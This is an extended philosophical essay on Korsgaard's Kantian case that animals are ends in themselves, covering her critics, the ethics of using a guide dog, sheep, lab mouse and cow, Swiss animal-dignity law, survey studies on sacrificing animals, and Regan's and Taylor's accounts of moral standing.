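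Kant argued that people must be able to claim land and other things as their own, because I can't freely grow wheat on a piece of land if you are allowed to move in at any time and plant beans. He thought people could make such claims only if everyone first possessed the earth in common. To support that assumption, he said that each person has a right to be wherever "nature or chance" has placed them.

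Korsgaard replies that nature or chance has placed the other animals here too, and that they also have to live off the earth. If this is why human beings possess the earth in common, then all animals should share in it. If we give up common possession, human beings lose their special claim, and all we have over the other animals is power. Kant held that it is wrong for one person to live entirely at another's mercy, even if the other is kind. Hume's weaker species lives this way, and Korsgaard argues that the other animals do too.

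Korsgaard concludes that we must give animals some legal protection, but does not work out which rights they should have. Her argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that animals are ours by default. It less clearly fits animals into Kant's theory of rights, because Kant defined freedom as independence from constraint by another's choice, whereas Korsgaard here needs it to mean being able to use one's body to make a decent life.

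### Whether we value our animal nature only because we are rational

A Kantian can agree that I value food and freedom from pain, but say that I value them only as parts of a rational being's life. I would then have to respect the animal nature of other people, but not of sheep. Kahn, Birch and Andrew Chignell all raise versions of this objection, although Chignell is a Kantian who would like the extension to animals to succeed.

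Birch points out that Korsgaard has to show that we *must* value ourselves as sentient beings to act rationally, not merely that we can or often do. He thinks a Kantian can answer each of her examples of animal goods. Food, comfort and freedom from pain and fear help keep us capable of reasoning, so they are good for us as rational beings. Sex for enjoyment may not be good for us in that way, but a rational agent need not regard it as good, and Kant did not. Korsgaard calls it arbitrary to restrict the presupposition behind rational action to what is good for rational beings. Birch adds that the restriction would be austere and "Vulcan-esque", after the coldly logical aliens in *Star Trek*, but notes that Vulcans can still act rationally.

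This may exempt beings like Vulcans, who pursue only what they need for reasoning, but most of us also pursue pleasures that we don't need for it. If I eat chocolate because I enjoy it, and I must take my end to be good, then I must take my enjoyment to be good. I could still say that my enjoyment is good only because I am a rational being, so Korsgaard needs another reply.

At Korsgaard's 2004 lecture, a member of the audience objected that someone might value only his rational nature. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who said this would be lying or deceiving himself. She compares him to a white man who says that in valuing his own freedom he values only the freedom of white men. That man would have to agree that his freedom wouldn't matter if he turned out to be a black woman, and we wouldn't believe that he really thought so. She then adapts a test that the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested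 to her. If you were about to lose your reason, but could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, could you really say that the torture wouldn't matter?

Kahn thinks some people could be indifferent to the prospect of being tortured after losing their reason. He asks his students about a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which you learn that someone will wipe your brain clean and then torture you. Only a few say you should be afraid. If people can be sincerely indifferent to being tortured after they lose their memories, he argues, they can also be indifferent to it after they lose their reason.

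If I think the victim won't be me, I may not fear the torture but still think it matters that somebody will be in agony. So the students' answers are weak evidence that such torture doesn't matter. Korsgaard's example has a similar weakness, since you may object to your own torture only because you care about yourself. We could ask instead about a stranger who has lost her reason. Nearly everyone would say that it matters whether she is tortured, but a Kantian could suggest that this is because she used to be rational.

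Kahn supports this suggestion by comparing our animal nature to our corpses. Many people care about what happens to their corpses without thinking that corpses are ends in themselves. They care because the corpses are their own. Perhaps we value our animal nature in the same way, because of the rational being it belongs to. Kahn also cites the widespread acceptance of factory farms and animal experiments as evidence that people do not value animal nature for its own sake.

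The comparison with corpses is not very convincing. People's attachment to the dead person is a natural explanation of why they mind what happens to a corpse, which feels nothing. Torture hurts, and that already explains why people mind it. Korsgaard could say that people who accept factory farms are inconsistent. Kahn replies that they are inconsistent only if they value their own animal nature for its own sake. If they sincerely value it only as the nature of a rational being, they can disregard a sow's suffering without contradicting themselves.

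Kahn's final objection applies whatever people happen to value. In the chocolate version of the regress argument, the power of rational choice is the condition for everything else being good. Kahn argues that, if so, our animal interests are good only because they are the interests of rational beings. Korsgaard had said that nothing in the argument implies this conclusion, but the original regress seems to imply it.

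Korsgaard could answer that when we confer value, we need not confer it on our power to do so. In her lecture, she says that autonomy enables us to demand that nobody torture us, but is not our reason for demanding it. This answer fits the vegetable-garden version of her argument better than the chocolate version, which concludes that rational choice itself has unconditional worth. So she seems to have to give up part of her original argument to include animals.

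### Whether only beings that confer value have standing

Korsgaard acknowledges that if something is good for someone, it doesn't follow directly that it is good absolutely. Some rational being has to treat it as good absolutely. Chignell begins with this gap. If you ask why I treat my garden as good absolutely, I can say only that it is good for me, and Chignell doubts that this is much of a reason. He thinks a Kantian could use the gap to exclude animals in either of two ways.

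One objection is that I treat the garden as good absolutely because it is good for *me*, not because it is good for some being or other. I would then have no reason to treat a sheep's good in the same way. Korsgaard had already answered a similar objection in her 2004 lecture. She argued that if my interests matter simply because they are mine, I have no reason to care about other people's, and they have no reason to care about mine. I can't even conclude that my interests will matter tomorrow until I explain what will make tomorrow's person me. Her reply works against this objection, but not against the claim that our interests matter because they are ours, where "we" are the beings who can confer value.

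Chignell also suggests that moral standing depends on this ability to confer value. If constructivism is right, things become good absolutely only when rational beings treat them as good. Sheep lack this important ability, so on this view a sheep would have a final good without having moral standing.

Korsgaard can reply that a newborn can't confer value on anything either, so Chignell's suggestion raises all the earlier problems about human beings who cannot reason. But Korsgaard claims that we are rationally committed to including animals, and Chignell can answer that claim without showing that the ability to confer value is the right test of moral standing. He needs only to describe a consistent position that excludes animals, and he seems to have done so.

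### Whether we owe these duties to animals

Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, grants Korsgaard's argument but concludes that it gives us duties towards animals "in name only". Korsgaard says that I can owe you a duty either because you have the authority to make a law for me or because a law gives you a claim on me. Animals have no such authority, so we can owe them duties only because the law gives them a claim. But Müller points out that if a duty protects a being that has no authority over us, Kant would call it a duty *regarding* that being rather than a duty towards it. Kant might say that an end in itself in Korsgaard's passive sense is a thing that we must treat in certain ways.

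Müller argues that Kant could even agree that animals "obligate" us in Korsgaard's sense, because when a frightened cat hisses, it unwittingly shows us what our duty to cultivate sympathy requires.

Kant and Korsgaard differ more than this suggests. Kant thinks ignoring the cat's fear is wrong because it dulls my sympathy, whereas Korsgaard thinks it is wrong because the fear is bad for the cat. On her view, a torturer who has no sympathy to lose still does wrong. But Müller is right that she does not give animals any authority over us. If we can have duties only to beings with such authority, she has not shown that we have duties to animals.

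Müller's second criticism is that Korsgaard's argument doesn't support the weight she gives these duties. She holds that animals' claims are as important as people's. Müller thinks that, on her argument, the only reason I must respect animals is to be consistent with what I claim for myself, and that this kind of consistency is not very important. If I have committed myself to growing vegetables, I should keep weeding them, but not if someone needs my help. Our duties regarding animals should likewise give way when they conflict with what we owe to people.

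But Korsgaard's argument for respecting other people also appeals to consistency. I claim to be an end in myself, so I must accept the same claim from you. If basing our duties to animals on consistency makes them weak, our duties to people should be weak too. Müller can point out that other people make this claim for themselves and sheep do not. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that a sheep's suffering matters less. Newborns don't make the claim either, and that doesn't show that their suffering matters less.

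### Doubts about the foundations

Some critics reject a step that comes before Korsgaard extends the argument to animals. Birch doubts that a rational being must take its ends to be good. He thinks he could regard eating a cake as bad, eat it anyway, and be no less rational. If Korsgaard insists that rational action requires us to value all sentient beings, he can reply that he doesn't value them all and so isn't capable of rational action in her demanding sense.

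Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, also rejects central ideas of Korsgaard's book, though he agrees that we should change how we treat animals, especially in farming. In a passage Kahn quotes, he says he hopes others will help him or leave him alone, but does not think his having an end gives them a reason to. Kahn replies that this undermines only one of Korsgaard's reasons for thinking we treat our ends as good for everyone. He adds that she means only that we expect others not to interfere, all else being equal.

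Another objection comes from constructivists who follow Hume. They agree with Korsgaard that nothing has value unless someone values it, but deny that there is anything every rational being must value. Korsgaard makes a similar point in *Fellow Creatures* when she denies that human beings are more important than animals. She holds that things are always important *to* someone, so we have to ask to whom human beings are more important. *What Can a Constructivist Say About Animal Ethics* (2023) raises the same question about her own conclusion, asking for whom an animal's good creates an obligation.

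The article draws on Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist who argues that a being can value things without valuing itself as an end. Street imagines an intelligent alien that lives like a worker ant. It cares about its queen and colony for their own sake, but regards its own life as a mere means of serving them. If such a being is possible, the fact that I value my garden doesn't prove that I must regard myself as an end in myself.

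Humean constructivism also has an unwelcome consequence. If someone like the Roman emperor Caligula valued torture above everything else, and his values were perfectly consistent, he would have reason to torture people. *What Can a Constructivist Say About Animal Ethics* accepts this as a theoretical possibility but argues that the rest of us would have reason, given our own values, to stop him. Similarly, we can appeal to people's existing dislike of suffering to persuade them to treat animals better. This may well be how people change their minds in practice, but it gives up Kant's idea that morality binds us whatever we care about.

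Martha Nussbaum accepts Korsgaard's conclusion about the worth of animals' lives but thinks it does not require such a controversial theory of value. In a passage from *Justice for Animals* that Kahn quotes, Nussbaum says that political principles should be acceptable to people with different religious and metaphysical views, so we should not base them on the claim that human beings create all value. Kahn replies that Korsgaard is defending a complete ethical theory, not only political principles, and that her argument would fail without this claim. He is right about her argument, but other arguments might support the same conclusion without that claim.

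Ellmers rejects Korsgaard's project more thoroughly in *Kant, Korsgaard and the animals*. He argues that Kant's text doesn't support her interpretation, and that her regress argument cannot justify even duties between persons.

### The two disputed premises

Most of the disagreement concerns two premises. The first is that in pursuing my ends, I must treat them as good for everyone and so claim to be an end in myself. Anyone who rejects it must give up this argument for respecting other people as well as animals, so it is a poor premise to attack if one wants to keep Kant's division between persons and things.

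The second premise is that I claim this standing as a being with a final good rather than as a rational being. Korsgaard makes a good case that a Kantian may accept this, and that Kant was wrong to think his argument ruled animals out. But she needs the stronger conclusion that a rational being must accept it. Her critics describe someone who values his own animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being, and she has not shown that he contradicts himself. He may be callous, but he can consistently admit that a sheep suffers and deny that its suffering gives him a reason to help.

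## What it would be to use an animal merely as a means

If Korsgaard is right that a sheep is an end in itself, a shepherd may still use it, because Kant only forbids using an end in itself *merely* as a means. But philosophers devised their accounts of mere use for people, who can agree to things, so they need changing before we can apply them to a sheep.

Four animals make useful test cases because many people would judge them differently: a guide dog, a sheep kept for its wool, a laboratory mouse that dies after a painful experiment, and a cow that has a good life until a farmer kills it painlessly.

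### Asking for consent an animal cannot give

Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, asks how her consent test applies to animals. They cannot give informed and uncoerced consent, and even kindness to them often involves the force or trickery that the test forbids. Someone who catches a stray cat in a baited cage uses both, even if she does so for the cat's own good. The cat then has no choice about living with whoever takes it home.

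Applied strictly, the consent test forbids all four uses, including that of the guide dog. We could accept this result and try to have nothing to do with animals. Camenzind calls this position abolitionism and mentions it as one of the relationships with animals that Kant's argument doesn't rule out. Korsgaard thinks it is too extreme and currently impossible, because what humans do will determine the fate of most animals anyway. A farmer who drains a marsh affects the frogs in it whether or not he wants anything from them.

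If we instead applied the test only to beings that can consent, it would forbid none of the four uses. But we don't reason in either of these ways about small children. A father may carry a screaming toddler to the dentist, but he may not enter her in a dangerous drug trial for money. She consents to neither, but the two acts differ in what they do to her and for whose sake they are done. A workable test for animals will probably have to depend on the same things.

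### Three revised tests

One possible test is whether the use is compatible with the animal's own good. Using a guide dog passes if the work suits the dog and its owner looks after it. Shearing passes if the shearer is careful, because most modern wool sheep do not shed their fleece and would suffer if nobody sheared them. But the test looks too easy to satisfy, because people created the need for shearing by breeding sheep to grow that much wool. If someone bred hens that panicked outside a cage, caging them would be compatible with their good too. The test therefore has to cover how we breed animals as well as how we treat them.

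On Korsgaard's revision, we may interact with animals in ways to which they would plausibly "consent if they could". She says these interactions are mutually beneficial and fair, and let the animals live something reasonably like their own sort of life. She thinks that keeping pets, or using guard dogs, search-and-rescue dogs and animals that help disabled people, might meet this standard if the animals have proper living conditions. Perhaps even using animals for wool, milk or eggs might meet it. But she finds it implausible that an animal would consent to being killed early for its meat or pelt, or to being tortured for scientific information.

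Fairness requires more than benefit to the animal. A stray dog might be better off working twelve hours a day for its food than starving, but the arrangement would still be unfair to it. Korsgaard finds a similar idea in Kant's rules about working animals, which she describes as standards of reciprocity as much as of kindness. A guide dog's owner would presumably owe it a comfortable retirement.

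It is hard to say what "if they could" means. A mouse that could understand a consent form would be very unlike a real mouse. It might volunteer for the experiment on utilitarian grounds, because the results would save thousands of other mice. To avoid this, we could ask what someone who cared only about the mouse's good would accept on its behalf. Korsgaard seems to have something like this in mind, since she explains plausible consent in terms of benefit, fairness and the animal's way of life. But then those three considerations determine whether the animal is used merely as a means, and the imagined consent is only a way of describing them.

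Korsgaard's revision also gives animals less protection than people in one respect. I may put a cat in a carrier just because the arrangement is fair and the cat would have agreed to it, but I may not force a competent adult into an arrangement for those reasons alone.

A much weaker test comes from Parfit's idea of regarding someone as a mere tool, which he illustrates with two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods work best, however much pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they are less effective. Parfit thinks only the first scientist treats her animals merely as means.

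Parfit's test rules out little besides total disregard for an animal. A farmer who gives his cow a good life and a painless death passes easily. A researcher who hurts and kills mice may also pass, if she would give up some of her data to spare them the worst pain. Most people who use animals have some such limit. The test identifies a callous attitude, but an animal gains little from having its interests considered if its owner always overrides them.

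| | Is the use compatible with the animal's good? | Would the animal accept it if it could? | Does the user avoid total disregard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide dog | Yes, with suitable work and good care | Yes, on fair terms | Yes |
| Shorn sheep | Yes, apart from doubts about breeding | Perhaps | Yes |
| Laboratory mouse | No | No | Yes, if the researcher limits its pain |
| Cow killed painlessly | Only if death does not harm it | No, in Korsgaard's view | Yes |

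Korsgaard's conclusion allows few exceptions for experiments on mice. In Harvard Medical School's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, she says that painful, invasive or fatal experiments are wrong and that we have no right to perform them. Her view is much stricter than Kant's, which allowed painful experiments for a good purpose.

### Whether a painless death harms the cow

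The cow is a harder case because nothing in its life hurts it. Some philosophers think animals have no sense of themselves as existing over time, so that an animal's life is a series of separate experiences. If so, they argue, we have reason not to cause an animal pain but no special reason not to kill it painlessly.

Korsgaard discusses a version of this view from Peter Singer, who wrote an imaginary conversation with his daughter Naomi about their dog, Max. Naomi protests that Max would lose everything by dying. Singer replies that although Max would have no more good experiences, they could have another dog bred, which would have good experiences in his place. Singer had argued in an earlier paper that human beings are not replaceable in this way, because we are aware of our lives and want to go on living.

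Korsgaard objects that Singer treats the dog Max as a mere location where good experiences happen. If that is all a subject is, a person is replaceable too. We could make up for the loss of someone who looks forward to next summer by producing someone else who looks forward to it just as much. To explain why this wouldn't console the person who dies, Singer has to say that her death is bad *for her*. But then it is hard to see why he can't say the same about Max.

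That is a good reply to the argument from replacement. A cow can lose years of grazing and company without ever having planned for them. The reply doesn't show that death is as bad for a cow as for a person, and Korsgaard allows that human beings may have more to lose. But a cow has no reason to accept the loss just because the farmer would lose more.

The farmer could let the cow live now that she exists, even if she would never have existed had he not intended to eat her. He might say that the arrangement as a whole is therefore good for her, but parents don't acquire the right to kill a child by having brought him into existence for some purpose.

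Even if the farmer uses the cow merely as a means, his customers may not. A review of Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* on the website Metapsychology points out that the meat market may not respond to any one shopper's choices. If so, nothing a particular shopper did explains the harm to this cow, and she could not have prevented it. The reviewer doubts that such a shopper uses any particular animal as a mere means, especially if she would stop the harm given the chance. A Kantian could reply that she still makes the cow's body serve her ends, much as someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle uses its owner's property without having caused the theft. But this reply has to extend "using" an animal to cover what happens after it is dead.

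### The dignity of the creature in Swiss law

Swiss law comes closer than most to prohibiting the use of animals merely as means. Article 120 of the Swiss constitution requires the federal government to take account of the "dignity of the creature" (*Würde der Kreatur*) when it makes laws about the genetic material of animals, plants and other organisms. The Animal Welfare Act of 2005 applies the idea to the treatment of animals generally and restricts, among other things, their "excessive instrumentalisation". Camenzind regards this restriction as part of Kant's legacy, although Kant denied that animals have dignity.

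The restriction has an exception that Kant's prohibition lacks. Under Article 3(a) of the Act, excessive instrumentalisation disregards an animal's dignity only if overriding interests cannot justify it. Officials first ask whether the treatment burdens the animal, such as through pain, fear, humiliation, a major change to its appearance or abilities, or excessive instrumentalisation. If it does, they weigh the burden against the interests the treatment serves. If those interests are weightier, the treatment counts as respecting the animal's dignity.

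In 2009 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court did a weighing of this kind for two planned experiments on the brains of rhesus monkeys in Zurich. It upheld the refusal to permit them because the burden on the monkeys was heavy and it was uncertain whether the research would bring any practical benefit in the foreseeable future. The court also referred to the dignity of the creature, which it distinguished from human dignity.

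A Kantian can welcome this decision but object to the reasoning behind it. If the monkeys were ends in themselves, their protection should not have depended on how promising the research was. We would not ask how promising the same experiment was if its subject were an unwilling person. In Kant's terms, anything that a sufficiently useful discovery can outweigh has only a price. On this view, the Swiss use Kant's word "dignity" for what he would have called a price.

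The law's defenders can say that officials weigh the burdens on an animal, not its dignity, and that its dignity is what requires them to justify those burdens. This is coherent, and it gives animals more than Kant did, because their interests now count for their own sake. But dignity then requires only that an animal's treatment be justified, and rules out no particular treatment. Such a law poses little threat to the guide dog and the sheep, the mouse's fate depends on the value of the experiment, and Swiss farmers may still slaughter the cow.

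Korsgaard has a more general objection to weighing, which doesn't depend on the idea of dignity. She thinks whatever is good or bad is good or bad for someone. If we take some pleasure away from Jack to give Jill a greater one, this is good for Jill and bad for Jack. There is no one for whom the result is better overall, so she denies that it makes sense to call it better. In the same way, an experiment may be bad for a mouse and good for future patients, but on her view we can't subtract the mouse's loss from the patients' gain.

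Korsgaard can still recognise some priorities. If nobody has a prior claim to our only dose of painkiller, we may give it to whoever is suffering most, because we harm no one by doing so. We might likewise choose to feed a starving person before a starving animal. But killing the animal to feed the person is different, because we would be harming someone. Korsgaard thinks we can't justify the killing by saying that it does the most good, though she does not say it would always be wrong.

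Korsgaard admits that her view is controversial, and it creates a serious problem. Most people think we can compare one mouse's brief discomfort with a cure for malaria, and that the discomfort matters less. If she is right that this comparison makes no sense, she needs another way to decide when a very small harm to one being is acceptable for the sake of a very large benefit to others. Asking whether the mouse would plausibly consent does not obviously provide one.

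According to Camenzind, most European regulations on animal experiments, like Switzerland's, now require researchers to weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit. He also notes that Austria (1988), Germany (1990) and Switzerland (2003) passed laws declaring that animals are not things, but that these laws have so far made little difference to how people treat animals.

### Korsgaard's case for legal rights

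Korsgaard wants the law to do more than this. She rejects the legal division of the world into persons and property, and argues for a separate standing for animals. She bases their legal rights on her argument that they share possession of the earth with us.

Korsgaard makes only a few suggestions about which rights follow. She thinks we may have duties to preserve the habitats of wild animals, and that domestic animals have a right not to starve. She does not propose that animals should own land, and she sees no hope of dividing up the world to leave enough for every creature, since some have to eat others. Her most far-reaching suggestion is that we have no right to animals' bodies, which "are not ours to do with as we please".

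This suggestion would rule out killing the cow and experimenting on the mouse. It also makes the sheep a harder case than it first appeared. If a sheep's body belongs to the sheep, its fleece presumably does too, and the shepherd needs some right to it. He could say that he takes the wool in fair exchange for food and shelter. Korsgaard's consent test is meant to assess this sort of bargain, but an animal cannot negotiate the terms.

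She wants enforceable rights, and not just better manners, because human beings dominate animals as an organised group, while each animal faces us alone. We organise ourselves by making laws, and the laws that classify animals as property let their owners do almost anything to them. She thinks some people will be cruel to animals as long as they can profit from it or hope that experiments on animals will lengthen their own lives.

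Korsgaard argues that granting animals rights need not commit us to policing nature, for example by protecting rabbits from foxes. She thinks this worry comes naturally to utilitarians, who ask how to make the world as good as possible, whereas a Kantian asks how we should treat those we deal with. We can avoid preying on animals ourselves even though we may be unable to rid the world of predators.

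Korsgaard's answer only partly resolves the worry. The Formula of Humanity also requires us to help others, and she agrees that helping someone in need is part of respecting him as an end in himself. If a rabbit is an end in itself, we need a reason why this part of the formula does not apply to it. Perhaps the reason is only that most attempts to help wild animals would fail or hurt other animals. In that case, our duties to rabbits could grow as we learned to help them more effectively.

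### "Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people"

Nozick considered a simpler position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice an animal if the benefit to people or other animals is greater than the animal's loss, but we may not sacrifice a person, however great the benefit. Swiss law on experiments works roughly like this.

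The slogan appeals to many people who think animals matter but find Korsgaard's conclusions too strict. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five but denied that we may do the same with people.

Nozick did not fully accept the slogan. He imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from eating people that utilitarianism would require us to feed it everyone, and he worried that human beings might be utility monsters to animals. If we always gained more from sacrificing an animal than it lost, utilitarianism for animals would let us sacrifice nearly all of them, and he thought this might make animals too subordinate to people. He also asked whether a view that counts only happiness and suffering would allow us to kill animals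 painlessly. He concluded that utilitarianism cannot be a complete moral theory even for animals, but did not work out an alternative.

Nozick's worry about subordination is serious for anyone who adopts the slogan as a compromise, because the slogan makes the cow's protection depend on how much people enjoy beef. A utilitarian could reply that the pleasure of a meal rarely outweighs a life of misery, and this may be enough to condemn factory farming. But the reply gives much less protection to a well-kept cow, particularly if the farmer replaces her with another.

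A utilitarian can accept the slogan as practical advice without believing that two different moralities are true. Reducing Suffering's *I'm Not Speciesist, I'm Just Utilitarian* argues that utilitarians have good reasons to act as if people had inviolable rights, and that many of these reasons apply only in human society. For example, if surgeons sometimes killed a patient to save five others, people would be afraid to go to hospital. Killing chickens does not have this effect, because other chickens do not hear about it and change their plans. So a utilitarian could treat people and chickens differently while giving their suffering equal weight. A Kantian would say that this protects people for the wrong reason, since it makes killing the patient acceptable whenever nobody would find out.

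### How people judge sacrifices of animals

Philosophers often assume that Nozick's slogan describes what most people believe. Caviola and colleagues tested this in ten studies with a total of 4,662 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. In the typical scenario, a virus will kill 100 individuals unless someone finds a vaccine by fatally infecting ten healthy ones. Participants rated infecting the ten from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). Some read about humans and others about animals, but the victims always belonged to the same species as those saved.

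The table gives results from five of the studies. The last column shows the size of the difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Who would be harmed to save more of the same kind | Participants in the study | Average rating, animals | Average rating, humans | Cohen's *d* |
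|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or humans, in the vaccine scenario | 905 | 4.85 | 2.85 | 1.13 |
| A zebra or a human, pushed off a footbridge to save five | 400 | 3.95 | 2.86 | 0.60 |
| Young pigs or human infants, in painful medical research | 200 | 5.39 | 4.34 | 0.67 |
| Chimpanzees or humans with severe cognitive impairments | 233 | 4.43 | 3.47 | 0.50 |
| Puppies or patients in a permanent vegetative state | 201 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 0.38 |

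In every comparison, participants were more willing to sacrifice animals than humans. But they did not judge the sacrifice of animals in purely utilitarian terms. In the vaccine study, average ratings for the five animal species were between 4.33 and 4.85, not far above the middle of the scale. Depending on the species, between 25% and 39% of participants said that killing the ten animals would never be right, no matter how many others it saved, compared with 65% for humans.

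A smaller study of 113 people tried to separate reluctance to do harm from the wish to save as many lives as possible. It included cases in which the harmful act would also save fewer lives, so both motives counted against it. Participants were far more reluctant to harm humans than pigs (*d* = 1.15). The difference in their wish to save the greater number was smaller and not statistically significant.

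Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply Kantian-style constraints to both humans and animals, but weaker ones to animals. They call this view "multilevel weighted deontology". Deontology forbids certain acts even when they would do more good. *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?* (Kahane and Caviola 2022) uses such evidence to challenge the assumption that Nozick's slogan is common sense.

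The evidence against the slogan is good but not as strong as the averages suggest. Another of the studies asked about destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred, and 155 of the 177 people asked gave an average rating below 7. Few of them can have thought that chairs have rights, so a rating of 5 for killing pigs may partly reflect reluctance to use the end of the scale. When 142 participants had to choose between "right" and "wrong", 80% said it was right to kill ten pigs to save a hundred pigs, and 51% said the same about humans. Only 18% in that study refused to sacrifice pigs no matter how many other pigs it would save, but their refusal is better evidence of a constraint than the average ratings are.

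Hypothetical answers may also differ from what people would do. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants believed that five caged mice were about to receive a painful shock, and could press a button to redirect it to a single mouse. Of those who faced the real cages, 84% pressed it, but only 66% of those who read about the situation said they would. In their own study, on the Oxford campus, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to write arguments supporting an invented campaign against medical research. When the research subjects were infants, 38% of participants helped, compared with 19% when the subjects were pigs.

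### What people think and what they are justified in thinking

In these studies, people's judgments fit neither Kant's nor Bentham's account of which features give a being moral protection. Participants believed the chimpanzees were more intelligent than the cognitively impaired patients, but were still readier to sacrifice the chimpanzees. They believed the puppies could suffer far more than the patients in a vegetative state, and said harming the puppies would be more unpleasant, but still thought it more permissible to kill the puppies. It made no detectable difference whether participants imagined the dogs as their own or as strangers' dogs.

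Intelligence had some influence in a study of 625 people, who were slightly less willing to sacrifice imaginary aliens that could plan and make decisions. Whether the aliens could feel pain made no difference. This surprised Caviola and colleagues, who suggest that they may not have described the aliens' capacity to suffer adequately. They attribute part of the overall preference for humans to speciesism, by which they mean giving animals less moral value just because of their species.

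These findings don't show whether the preference is justified. A survey can refute a philosopher who says that everyone shares his intuition, but most people could be wrong about animals, as most people once were about slavery. Kahane and Caviola end their paper by asking whether findings like these might give us reason to distrust our intuitions by revealing where they come from.

To debunk the preference for the vegetative patients, we would have to trace it to something morally irrelevant. The experiment suggests that it does not come from beliefs about reason or suffering. That leaves membership of the human species as a likely source, and species has no weight under Kant's own principle. But some philosophers hold that calling someone human already recognises a moral claim, and would say that the participants had noticed something real. Psychology cannot settle that dispute, because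 whether species matters is a moral question.

Philosophers who think moral standing comes in degrees may still take encouragement from the findings. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, asks why Korsgaard treats moral status as a matter of category rather than degree. Participants seem to think in degrees, since they protected humans most, animals less and objects least. But they also protected dogs slightly more than pigs (*d* = 0.28), though the two are similar in intelligence and emotional capacity. People keep dogs as pets and eat pigs, which may explain the difference but does not give a pig a weaker claim to protection than a dog.

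## Whether being alive is enough

Anyone who counts dogs and pigs as ends in themselves has to say which other living things count. A cow is alive, but so is the grass it eats, which grows towards the light and repairs itself after grazing. The American philosopher Tom Regan proposed a test that picks out animals with a fairly rich mental life, while Paul Taylor, also American, proposed one that picks out everything that lives.

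### Regan's subjects-of-a-life

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan argued that some beings have inherent value, which does not depend on their usefulness to anyone, and that we must not treat them merely as means. A being has this value if it is what he called a "subject-of-a-life". *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth* (1993) quotes his list of the capacities involved:

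- beliefs and desires
- perception, memory and a sense of the future, including its own future
- an emotional life, with feelings of pleasure and pain
- interests in getting what it prefers and in its own welfare
- the ability to act in pursuit of its goals

Regan added psychological identity over time and a life that goes well or badly for the being itself. He mainly had in mind normal mammals at least a year old. A dog can meet these conditions without asking what it ought to do, so Regan requires much less than Kant. But he seems to require more than sentience, because a creature might feel pain without remembering yesterday or expecting tomorrow. Dorf on Law's *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience* (2016) suggests that Regan saw less difference between being sentient and being a subject-of-a-life, since he appears to have thought that only a subject-of-a-life can suffer.

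All subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value, however happy their lives are. This value differs in kind from the value of their pleasant experiences, so no amount of pleasure can make up for the loss of a subject. On this view, a farmer can't make up for killing a contented cow by breeding another.

Regan treated his condition as sufficient for inherent value but not necessary. Newborn babies may lack some of the capacities on the list, and he didn't want to conclude that we may treat them as we like. But one of his reasons for protecting babies is that it fosters a culture in which people take individual rights seriously. This is uncomfortably close to Kant's reason for being kind to dogs. If it were the only reason, we would be protecting the baby for other people's sake. Regan's test therefore leaves open whether a newborn or an oak tree has moral standing.

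It is hard to settle these cases by asking what inherent value is, because Regan gives no account of what it consists in, as Chignell (2020) points out in a review of Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*. The philosopher Raymond Frey, a long-standing critic of Regan, wrote in a comment published by the National Humanities Center (2011) that he knew of nobody in ethical theory who had "made sense of" Regan's "inherent value notion".

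Regan's argument for inherent value is that it explains why we may not sacrifice one individual to benefit others. If individuals mattered only as containers for good experiences, we could destroy one whenever this produced more good experiences elsewhere. This is a respectable way to argue, and every moral theory leaves something unexplained. But someone who thinks we *may* sacrifice a mouse to cure a disease has no reason to suppose that the mouse has inherent value. And because Regan doesn't say what inherent value consists in, his readers have little basis for deciding whether the oak has it.

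### Taylor's respect for nature

In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1981) counted oaks among the beings that matter morally. His theory has three parts: an attitude of respect, a set of beliefs that supports the attitude, and rules of conduct. Its central idea is that every organism is a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities are directed towards its own good. A bulldozer that crushes an oak's roots therefore harms the oak, even if the oak feels no pain.

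We can reconstruct the argument with the help of *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, a set of university notes on his theory:

1. Every organism is a teleological centre of life.
2. So every organism has a good of its own, and things can benefit or harm it whether or not it is aware of them.
3. We can therefore judge events from an organism's standpoint and act for its sake.
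4. Human beings are members of the earth's community of life, like every other organism. We depend on the rest of it and are not superior to it.
5. Anyone who accepts all this should regard every organism as having inherent worth, and as having it equally.
6. We therefore owe every organism respect.

Taylor's theory applies only to individual organisms. A species or an ecosystem has no good beyond the good of its members, and a stone has no good at all. A guided missile behaves as if it had a goal, but the goal belongs to the people who built it.

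Some critics reject the argument's first premise. Gene Spitler objected that it is a factual error to say that organisms pursue their own good. It is not obvious what a plant's own good is. An annual poppy reproduces by putting its reserves into seed and then dies, and it is hard to say whether this is good for the individual plant.

Others accept that an oak has a good but deny that its good gives us any reason to act. They ask why we should care what happens to the oak if the oak doesn't. Taylor's side answers that we can harm an organism's welfare even if it has no preferences. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this kind of harm should matter morally. Taylor treats having a good as only a precondition of inherent worth, so he still needs the fourth step to establish that worth.

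The fourth step combines ecology with an argument against human superiority. Taylor argues that if we call ourselves superior because we can do mathematics, we are judging abilities by their value in a human life, whereas climbing trees is worth more to a monkey than mathematics. If he is right that there is no neutral way to rank species, then oaks are not inferior to us, but it does not follow that they have the same worth as us, or any worth at all. Korsgaard also thinks it makes almost no sense to rank the good of different species, yet she does not include plants among the beings that count morally.

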